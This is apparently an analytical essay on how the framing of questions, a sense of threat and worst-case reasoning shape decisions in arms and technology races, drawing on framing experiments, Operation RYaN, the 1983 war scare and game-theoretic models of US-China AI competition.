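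These results fit poorly with prospect theory. The tone of the descriptions explained much of what people chose, which suggests they were partly sorting options into good and bad without weighing the amounts. But theories based only on such sorting predict no effect when the descriptions are complete. Of the theories DeKay compared, only a newly adjusted one, which starts from the tone of the descriptions, could explain all the results. It still needs testing on data that DeKay did not use to develop it.

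Gaines tested whether the effect would persist when the choice felt real. In autumn 2020, he asked 1,000 Americans to imagine setting pandemic policy for their own state, where lifting all restrictions would lead to 600 deaths a week. The wording shifted choices by only about 5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The people closest to the pandemic showed, if anything, a larger effect than others. Among those who knew somebody who had died of COVID, the gap was about 20 points, though there were too few of them to be sure. Months of hearing about such choices may have reduced the effect by making people think more carefully, but then those closest to the pandemic should have shown the smallest effect. Gaines had also changed the lives-saved version to mention saving 200 "of those 600 people", which made it easier to see that the two options were equal on average. He doubted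 that this was the main reason for the smaller effect, because the answers to the deaths version differed most from the original.

His result was also unusual. He compared it with 11 other estimates made in 2020, and most of those were at least as large as the 2014 estimate, though none matched the original.

### When somebody argues back

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing, covering changes in emphasis as well as rewording. Framing had a medium-sized effect on people's attitudes and emotions but a negligible one on their behaviour. The effect was also small in the more realistic experiments, in which people heard competing frames, as they usually do in politics.

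This evidence is about citizens, but it suggests when framing is most likely to matter inside a government. If the foreign and defence ministries each describe a decision in their own way, the effects of their frames may largely cancel out. A leader who sends every adviser the same question is much less protected from framing, because the advisers may disagree about the answer without challenging how the question is worded.

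### Do politicians resist wording better?

Kahneman doubted that politicians would be less swayed by wording just because they make risky decisions for a living. Gaines quotes him recalling that Tversky had tried the problem on public-health officials, who were also swayed by the wording and responded to the inconsistency with "embarrassed silence".

The best direct test comes from Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*. They gave the disease problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 1,557 citizens of the same countries. Their *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* give the share who chose the gamble:

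| Group | Lives saved | Deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All politicians | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| All citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| Belgian politicians (82) | 41% | 83% | 42 points |
| Canadian politicians (43) | 34% | 79% | 45 points |
| Israeli politicians (29) | 53% | 69% | 16 points |

Overall, the wording affected politicians' choices about as much as citizens'. The Israeli figures look different, but they include only 29 politicians, so both the gap between the wordings and the contrast with the other countries could be due to chance.

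Sheffer and colleagues also tested whether politicians would put more money into a disappointing programme. In their scenario, a government had lent small businesses $500 million and had not got all of it back. Officials wanted another $100 million, which they said would recover the rest. Of the politicians, 84 per cent voted for the extra money, compared with 71 per cent of citizens.

Sheffer and colleagues see this as a stronger tendency to escalate a commitment after losing money. But politicians were no more likely to fund the programme when the shortfall was $200 million (81 per cent) than when it was $50 million (86 per cent). They may simply be more willing than other people to fund programmes, especially one that officials expect to pay for itself.

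Other studies of politicians broadly agree that describing outcomes as gains or losses changes choices. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians in the United States and found that the wording changed their choices. Reminding them that voters would judge them made those who wanted re-election take more risks. In the parliamentary study, a similar reminder had no clear effect.

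Weinberg (2023), in *Feelings of Trust, Distrust and Risky Decision-Making in Political Office*, found that national politicians in Britain, Canada and South Africa also tended to avoid risks when choosing between gains and take risks when choosing between losses. How strongly they did so depended partly on whether they felt the public trusted them.

In 2022 Kertzer collected 162 comparisons from 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary people. He tested whether the experimental treatment, such as a change of wording, had affected the two groups differently. After he corrected for the differences that would arise by chance among so many comparisons, only 19 (12 per cent) showed a significant difference.

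Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, rechecked this result and pointed out that two groups will also look alike if the treatment affects neither of them. Only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on the elites. Elites and public differed significantly in 43 per cent of cases where the treatment had affected the public, and in 63 per cent of cases where it had affected the elites.

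These percentages rest on few cases and are probably too high. Selecting the treatments with significant effects also selects those in which chance exaggerated the effect in one group, which makes the groups look further apart. Still, Guntermann and Lenz give good reason not to treat the 12 per cent figure as proof that leaders think like everyone else.

The reservation matters less for the disease problem, since both groups in the parliamentary study clearly responded to the framing. Guntermann and Lenz also found that when they left out experiments on well-known psychological biases, the share of their pooled comparisons showing a difference between elites and the public rose from 23 to 30 per cent. The two groups therefore seem most alike in these biases, and may differ more on subjects that elites know well.

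Leaders also rarely decide alone, but their advisers may not correct their biases. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne, reports three large group experiments that tested whether groups are less prone than individuals to biases such as taking risks to avoid losses. Wayne told the Harvard Gazette that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction. This makes sense if everyone has read the same description of the problem, because nobody has a different starting point from which to object.

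### Asking people about an AI race

Few experiments have varied the wording of a technology race itself. In January 2019 the research centre GovAI published one on the United States and China, which it describes in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Every American in the experiment first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

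- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

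On average, people agreed weakly with both statements, and their answers to one barely predicted their answers to the other. Only the article with the Musk quotation clearly changed opinion, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The reason is unclear, because the article with the Hawking quotation gave the same warning about war and had no such effect. Three articles and two statements gave six chances to find an effect, so the one clear effect could partly be luck.

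The experiment also could not measure the effect of a race frame, because every participant read that a race was beginning. To measure it, GovAI would have needed another group that read about the same investments with no mention of a race.

Many of these Americans may already have thought their country was behind. In the same survey, 45 per cent rated China's AI research as above average for an industrialised country, and another 7 per cent rated it the best in the world. Only 36 per cent rated their own country's research as above average, and another 10 per cent rated it the best. Yet at a leading AI conference in 2017, 34 per cent of the people presenting papers worked in the United States and 23 per cent in China.

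More recent polls show that answers depend heavily on whether the question mentions a trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports how much 2,000 Americans think it matters that their country leads the world in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes polls by the firm Change Research that made voters choose between strict rules and the lead over China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports another poll, which compared support for limits on AI with support for leading China in technology.

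| Poll | Who commissioned it | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | RAND itself, from its own income and donations | How important US leadership in AI is, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave at least 6, and 37% gave 10 |
| Change Research, March 2025, 2,299 voters | Change Research itself | Whether to keep the US lead and slow China down | A majority said yes |
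| The same poll | Change Research itself | Whether to have stricter rules even if US companies became less competitive | A majority said yes |
| Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 voters | Change Research itself | Stricter rules, or the lead over China | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Poll published in March 2026 | Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations | Support for AI guardrails and copyright protection, and the importance of leading China | Guardrails and copyright protection had more support |

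RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that the United States must win the race, while Swartz concluded that most voters would put safety first. A politician could quote either poll accurately, but the two give quite different impressions of what Americans want.

A change of opinion between 2025 and 2026 is unlikely to explain the difference, because in March 2025, around the time of RAND's survey, Change Research found majorities both for keeping the lead and for stricter rules at the expense of competitiveness. People can want to be ahead and still think that safety matters more, but they had no way to express the second view when answering RAND's question.

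Voters in the forced choice were asked to accept that the United States might lose its lead because of strict rules, but the question did not specify how likely that was or what would follow. They might have answered differently if it had mentioned Chinese military superiority. The Human Artistry Campaign also had an interest in the result, because AI threatens the work of the artists it represents.

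Leaders may misjudge public opinion even when no pollster has misled them. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared surveys of foreign policy elites and the American public from 2004 to 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

### Choosing from somebody else's list

Nearly all of these studies gave people a fixed set of options. A student in the disease experiment could not ask for a third programme, and a voter who wanted the United States and China to adopt the same strict rules did not have that option in the forced choice. Weinberg notes that politicians do not get their "choice of choices" either, because institutions limit what reaches them. But somebody in a government has to draw up the list of options, and experiments on wording provide little evidence about how that person searches for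 them.

An exception is the simulated crisis in *Problem Representation, Option Generation, and Poliheuristic Theory*, in which perceived threat affected the options that came to mind.

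## What does a sense of threat do to the questions people ask?

People who feel threatened may think of different options partly because they take in less information. This idea is part of the threat-rigidity hypothesis, which the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981. Amabile and Conti (1999) write in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity* that the three researchers used "threat" to mean an outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests.

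The hypothesis is that under threat, people use fewer sources of information, and control passes to fewer people, usually those at the top. Both changes push people towards the response they have practised most. Staw and colleagues expected the same pattern at three levels. A person attends to fewer things and falls back on habit. A group unites behind its leader and ignores members who suggest something different. An organisation relies on fewer channels of information and refers more decisions upwards.

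Staw and colleagues' hypothesis has implications for the questions people ask, although they were not writing about questions. If a few people at the top pose the question and everyone else unites behind them, nobody is likely to suggest a different one. The leaders are also likely to reuse a question from an earlier crisis.

Staw and colleagues based the threat rigidity hypothesis on a review of earlier research and collected no new data. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* notes that the studies of individuals were mostly from the 1940s and 1950s. The studies also used "threat" and "control" in overlapping senses, and Staw and colleagues admitted that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked.

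Some later research supports them. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies of groups whose members disagreed about a decision. Members who felt threatened held on to their first views more rigidly and processed information with more bias than members who saw the situation as a challenge. In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov found in a quasi-natural experiment that firms at risk of losing knowledge could become more rigid in their research and development.

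Staw and colleagues did not expect every threat to have this effect. They predicted that dissent would grow and the leader's control would weaken if a group blamed its own failings or did not expect to win. They expected the most conformity in a group that blames an outsider and thinks it can win, which is how a government in a technology race may well see itself. They did not think rigidity was always harmful, because a response that worked before may work again when circumstances change gradually. Rigidity is more dangerous when circumstances change radically, as they may when a rival develops a new kind of weapon.

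More than forty years later, the limits of the hypothesis are still unclear. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025), a review in the Journal of Management, found that many scholars had used the theory without keeping to its assumptions. It called for a clearer account of which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions, and for better methods of tracking the effects over time. The hypothesis therefore gives a reason to check whether a threatened government asked narrower questions, but it can't show that the government did so.

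### When threat widens the search

Prospect theory, by contrast, predicts that people facing a loss will take more risks. The threat of a loss may also make them search harder and consider less familiar options.

*Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) suggests that the two theories concern different threats. People who expect to lose resources, such as money, try something new, but people who expect to lose control stick to what they know. For example, a university that might lose funding adopted new budgeting practices, while activist organisations adopted conventional structures to keep control. In earlier surveys, managers' ratings of the two kinds of threat correlated at only 0.50 to 0.56, so managers seem to tell them apart.

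George and colleagues propose this but do not test it, and many threats involve both kinds of loss. They also accept that when uncertainty and possible losses are extreme, prospect theory predicts much the same behaviour as threat rigidity. That exception could cover most decisions about nuclear war.

Another possibility is that threat leads people to consider more ways of reaching a goal but fewer goals. Kennedy's memorandum of April 1961 fits this pattern. He was willing to consider nuclear rockets, round-the-clock work and a landing on the Moon, but only as ways of beating the Soviets.

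Fear does not affect everyone in the same way, either. *Beyond Positivity* (Lebel, Sanders and Menges, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of people at work during the COVID-19 pandemic. Only half of the relationships it coded between negative emotions and outcomes such as engagement and burnout were harmful, while 35 per cent showed no effect and 11 per cent were beneficial. These outcomes are very different from decisions about weapons, but the findings are a reason not to assume that frightened people always think badly.

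If a sense of threat does narrow the questions people ask, it should push them toward questions they can answer with less information. Three such shifts matter in a race: from "How likely is it?" to "Can we rule it out?", from "Should we?" to "How fast can we?", and from "What do they intend?" to "What could they do?"

### From "How likely is it?" to "Can we rule it out?"

In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, the CIA's director briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. According to the journalist Ron Suskind in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that even a 1 per cent chance of the scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb had to be treated "as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind called this the one percent doctrine and argued that it guided American policy for years.

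Suppose an attack would do 100 units of damage to a country and has a 1 per cent chance of happening. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so a precaution that removes the danger completely is worth buying, on average, at any price below 1. If the government has to treat the attack as certain, it counts the loss as 100, and a precaution that costs 30 looks well worth buying even though that is 30 times the expected loss.

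The doctrine also does not settle which danger to act on. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that nearly anything has a 1 per cent chance of happening. There may be a 1 per cent chance that a suspected weapon exists, and also a 1 per cent chance that a war to remove it would lead to something worse. A government that treated both as certain would have to both go to war and avoid it.

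In practice the Bush administration did not treat every such threat as certain. Washington Monthly takes this as a sign that the doctrine was really a justification for ignoring unwelcome analysis. If so, officials chose which threats to act on for other reasons, and under the doctrine they did not have to show that those threats were likely.

Worst-case reasoning can still be sound, especially when the loss would be ruinous, the precaution takes few resources, and the precaution doesn't increase the danger. If the attack in the example would cause a loss of 10,000 units, the expected loss would be 100, and using 30 to prevent it would make sense even if no one treated the attack as certain. Small risks of ruin also add up. A 1 per cent chance each year comes to about 40 per cent over fifty years, and a destroyed country can't recover its losses later.

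The last condition is the easiest to miss. Suppose a precaution would halve the damage from an attack, but would also alarm the rival so much that an attack became three times as likely:

| | Chance of attack | Damage | Expected loss | Loss if treated as certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 1% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Precaution that alarms the rival | 3% | 50 | 1.5 | 50 |

The precaution makes the country worse off, even before anyone pays for it. But a leader who treats the attack as certain sees only that the damage falls from 100 to 50. The leader can't count the harm done by provoking the rival, because an attack that is already certain can't become more likely.

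By these standards, investigating what the Pakistani scientists had been doing was an easy decision, because nuclear terrorism would be catastrophic and an investigation is cheap. A war would clearly be expensive, and it might create new enemies. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* adds that preparing for the worst case everywhere takes time and resources that analysts could spend working out which dangers are likely and how to avoid them.

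### From "Should we?" to "How fast can we?"

Suskind also quotes Cheney as saying at the briefing that the matter was "not about our analysis" but "about our response". If leaders have already decided to respond, their staff can discuss only how and when.

Something similar can happen in a technology race. In his memorandum, Kennedy asked whether people were working 24 hours a day and, if not, why not. A question about speed appeals to people under pressure because they can answer it with a schedule and measure progress every week. Answering "Should we?" takes much more information, and the answer may be no. If control has moved up the hierarchy, the people doing the work may never hear that question. Secrecy makes this more likely, as the debate over the hydrogen bomb showed.

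Asking about speed is reasonable when a danger is close and further debate would waste time. The risk is that nobody returns to the earlier question when the facts change. In the example of North and South, suppose that North starts building its satellite-blinding device because it estimates an 80 per cent chance that South will build regardless. A year later, new intelligence lowers that estimate to 30 per cent. A mutual halt is now worth 72 and building is still worth 45, so North should offer the halt. But officials who ask only "How fast can we?" will conclude from the same intelligence only that they have a little more time to build.

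### From "What do they intend?" to "What could they do?"

Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB until 1982 and then led the Soviet Union, had a fairly calm view of American intentions. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) quotes the record of his July 1981 conversation with Erich Mielke, head of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. Andropov said that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough military superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting.

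The capabilities the Americans might soon have were more frightening. They were developing missiles accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet nuclear arsenal on the ground. In 1983 President Reagan also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences that might stop the surviving Soviet missiles. Warsaw Pact leaders feared that Washington could then strike first without suffering retaliation.

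There are good reasons to ask about capabilities. Weapons take years to build and are hard to hide, while a government can change its intentions quickly or lie about them. But knowing what a rival could do only sets a limit on the danger, and doesn't show how likely the rival is to act. Relying on intentions can also mislead. When Britain's intelligence service, MI6, first heard that the Soviets feared a surprise attack, its experts doubted that the Kremlin could misunderstand the West so badly, according to CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky*. The experts were confident of Western intentions, which Moscow had to guess at.

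### Operation RYaN

In May 1981, two months before his conversation with Mielke, Andropov gave KGB officers a much starker account. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, he told a closed meeting that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence would look for the signs together, in an effort they called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

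Andropov's statements are easier to reconcile if he thought an attack was unlikely but wanted to rule it out. Soviet leaders had lived through Hitler's surprise attack in 1941, and Fischer argues that this memory influenced Operation RYaN. The memory may have suggested the wrong remedy, because RYaN was a way of collecting more warnings, and Miles points out that the Soviet failure in 1941 was more in reaction than in intelligence.

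*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the instructions that KGB headquarters sent to its London station in February 1983 for uncovering any preparations for a nuclear attack. The 20 tasks included finding out where officials might take shelter, checking how much blood was in blood banks, and watching the heads of churches and banks. Officers also looked for unusual numbers of lights on at night and changes in the price of blood, although British donors gave blood for free, as the Nuclear Museum notes. By 1986 the full list had 292 indicators, including a crowded White House car park and the mass slaughter of livestock.

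Most of these things can happen for ordinary reasons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for MI6, said that officers had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it". The reports then alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. Gordievsky called this a vicious circle.

A simple calculation shows how such a circle could mislead. Suppose headquarters initially puts the chance that Washington is preparing an attack at one in a thousand, and that each warning sign is three times as likely to appear if an attack is being prepared. If officers chose a few signs in advance and reported whatever they found, each independent sign that appeared would triple the odds. Five would raise the probability to about 20 per cent and seven to about 69 per cent, while signs that failed to appear would lower it.

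But if officers search through hundreds of indicators and send in only the alarming ones, they will soon find seven whether or not anyone is planning a war. Those seven reports contain almost no information, so the probability of war should stay close to one in a thousand. If headquarters forgets that its own question produced the reports, it will think that war is more likely than not.

The KGB's annual reports for 1981 and 1982 and the Stasi's files confirm that RYaN existed and what its officers looked for. The claim that these officers passed on warnings they did not believe rests mainly on Gordievsky's account. It is plausible, since others also doubted the programme. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, thought it a "burdensome waste of time". Even so, the KGB was still producing monthly RYaN reports in April 1989, long after relations with Washington had improved.

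### How close did the 1983 scare come to war?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases and suggested that the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun.

Some American officials came to believe that war had been close. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body, concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The board was more cautious about the exercise itself, saying the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge. In *Apocalypse Averted*, Kaplan (2021) argued from newly released State Department documents that the two countries had come closer to nuclear war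 than historians had known.

Miles disagrees, and he has the better evidence on what Warsaw Pact officials thought. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance and described it as a rehearsal. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Some Soviet forces did go on alert, but the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, when a real attack would have been easiest to hide. When the Politburo next met, on 15 November, it discussed domestic matters.

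Six weeks before the exercise, a Soviet satellite system had falsely reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning, and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgement. Miles argues that commanders who seriously expected a surprise attack would have questioned that judgement.

Miles's evidence has gaps too. The KGB's own archives remain largely closed, nobody has found a RYaN report from November 1983, and former Soviet officials may prefer not to remember being frightened. Miles also describes RYaN in 1983 as little more than a research project, which is true of the computer system at its centre but probably not of the whole operation. According to Fischer, KGB stations received their first instructions in November 1981, and a former officer in Washington recalled that RYaN material went into the Politburo's daily briefings.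 The reports could therefore have alarmed Soviet leaders well before the computer system worked.

Soviet leaders' fear of war was also real, whatever its connection with the exercise. The National Security Archive's *Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) includes documents showing that concern about the risk of war that autumn reached the Politburo and the General Staff. In June 1983, Andropov warned the American envoy Averell Harriman four times about nuclear war through miscalculation, according to American notes published by the Archive. The evidence best fits the reading that Soviet leaders feared an accidental war but did not believe Able Archer was cover for a deliberate one. Gordievsky's telegram, if it existed, would show that RYaN could produce a false alarm, but there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders came close to acting on one.

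Soviet officers also checked for an attack by listening every hour to the circuits NATO would use to release its nuclear weapons, and they believed they would recognise a real order. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that RYaN's indicators needed revising and that the services had to avoid being deceived by them. Wolf added a note that somebody had to keep assessing whether events really amounted to a crisis, in effect asking for someone to return to the question "How likely is it?"

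## Can asking how to get there first create the race it assumes?

Operation RYaN mainly misled the people who ran it. A crash programme to build a weapon can also provoke the rival, who may see it and start one of its own. A mistaken belief that the rival is racing can then become true.

### The security dilemma

John Herz gave this problem its name in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that no higher authority protects must look after their own safety, so they acquire power. This makes other groups less secure, and they prepare for the worst. The process keeps going because nobody can ever feel entirely safe. Herz thought the dilemma was as old as human society and that the atomic bomb had only made it more extreme.

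Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the dilemma more exactly as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors. But Britain before the First World War needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. The British saw the threat from the German fleet but often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

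The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not understand it. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive may assume that its rival knows this too, and then treat any objection as proof of hostile plans. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. He said that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical warning that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth".

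### Two games that differ in one number

Jervis used two games to show when states can escape the security dilemma. One is Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter has reason to leave only if he fears that another will.

Suppose North and South each decide whether to race to build the device that blinds satellites. Each cell gives North's score, then South's, and the numbers are again invented.

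| Stag hunt | South restrains | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| North races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability, in North's view, that South will race. North can then expect:

Restraint: 4 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 4 − 4p

Racing: 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 3 − p

Restraint is better when 4 − 4p is greater than 3 − p, that is, when p is below 1/3. If North puts p at 20 per cent, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. At 50 per cent, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so North may race even though it would prefer that neither side did.

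Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | South restrains | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| North races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now worth 5 − 3p, which is more than 4 − 4p at every value of p. South reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 when they could each have had 4. If they play only once, no amount of reassurance will change this outcome.

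Framing a question can therefore amount to choosing a game, or choosing a value of p within it. Officials who ask "Can the rival do it?" and slide from "can" to "will" have in effect set p close to 1. When p is 0.9, restraint is worth only 0.4 and racing 2.1, so they race even in the stag hunt. The belief that whoever is first wins everything instead raises the value of racing alone, which moves the players from the stag hunt towards the prisoner's dilemma. Even a small increase matters, because if racing alone is worth 3.5, North should restrain itself only when p is below 1/5.

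A 1903 British army memorandum, which Jervis quotes, considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum favoured building. It left out the fourth possibility, that neither would build, which would have left Britain equally secure and saved the money. Building may still have been the right choice, if the advantage of having the only railway was worth more than the cost. But a reader could not tell from the memorandum whether Britain was in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

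Recent papers on AI disagree about whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats it as a stag hunt, giving mutual restraint a value of 5, racing alone 3, a mutual race 1 and being left behind 0. With those values, restraint is the better choice when the probability that the rival races is below 2/3. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also treats a race to superintelligence as a stag hunt, because racing is so dangerous for everyone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma by measuring a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By that measure, a state that pauses while its rival continues always loses. The disagreement is largely about what counts as success, which the authors decide when they choose the payoffs.

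In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a game between states that depends on how bad they think it would be to lose control of superintelligence. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, an estimate from surveys of researchers, though the structure of the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. If states regard the catastrophe as much worse than losing the race, both pause. If they fear the rival's victory more, both race. In between, there can be a stag hunt, or a game in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A government that asks only how to win never estimates how bad losing control would be, although that estimate determines which game it is playing.

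### How one side's sprint changes the other's estimate

Jervis observed that a hunter who merely voices suspicion makes the others more likely to leave the hunt, which gives the hunter a better reason to leave too. Starting to build a technology can have the same effect among rivals.

Suppose North and South are in the stag hunt and each puts the chance that the other will race at 25 per cent. Both restrain themselves. Then North's leaders ask whether South could build the device, hear that it could, and start a crash programme. South's analysts notice construction at North's laboratories, which they think is twice as likely when North is racing as when it is not. This doubles their odds that North is racing from 1:3 to 2:3, a probability of 40 per cent. Since 40 per cent is above the threshold of 1/3, South starts racing as well.

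North's intelligence service soon reports South's new programme. North's leaders conclude that they were right about South and began just in time, although South was not racing when they made their decision. A historian who looked only at the later evidence would probably agree with them.

South's reaction depended on how close its estimate already was to the threshold. If the estimate had started at 10 per cent, the same construction would have raised it to only 18 per cent, and South would have kept holding back. A question can create a race only if the rival was willing to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, South would have raced anyway.

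In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz warns that an American crash programme in AI could set off the Chinese effort it is meant to beat. Mateusz also points out that a country can win a race and still be worse off than if it had never raced.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's haste. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants competed in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. The unsafe choice paid more and moved them 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but it increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of a player choosing unsafe development in the next round by roughly 80 per cent.

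Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers had planned to test whether the size of the risk or people's attitudes to risk affected their choices, and they found no support for either. They looked at the effect of opponents afterwards, so a new experiment should test it again. The setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an accident with a dangerous technology could harm both sides.

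### Does it help to know how far the rival has got?

Intelligence about how far a rival has got can make a race more dangerous. It is different from intelligence about whether the rival will race, which seems an obvious remedy if races start from mistaken beliefs.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams building a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

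The model compares three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, even their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everything. Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Type of race | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

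Ignorance is safest in both rows. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but then it wins only if the other team is even weaker. When all capabilities are public, the stronger team takes risks whenever the other is close behind. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The second row shows that among less bitter rivals, when cutting corners matters more than capability, knowing everything can be safer than knowing only one's own position.

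In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought this assumption too strong because research involves luck. They added a number that sets how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.1 ahead after subtracting safety wins 62 per cent of the time when this number is 5, and 99 per cent when it is 50.

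The change reverses the result about information in many races. When states learn about a rival, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart and cut corners if they turn out to be close. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, so public information is safer than private information. In the main example, this is true when decisiveness is below about 6. Highly decisive races are usually more dangerous, and the danger also rises if the loser's own tests can cause a disaster.

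Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private information. The cases help explain the theory but are too few to test it. Their example of a dangerous public race is the space race, which they admit was probably less risky than many other races.

A rival can also learn about a laboratory's progress from a message about something else. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof that it has found a dangerous capability. The warning does not reveal how advanced its research is, but advanced projects produce such findings more often. Suppose that half of all laboratories have such a finding, and that 60 per cent of those have passed a key milestone, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. A rival would initially put the chance that the laboratory has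 passed the milestone at 40 per cent. The warning would raise that estimate to 60 per cent, which may give the rival a reason to hurry.

### Laggards who still have a chance

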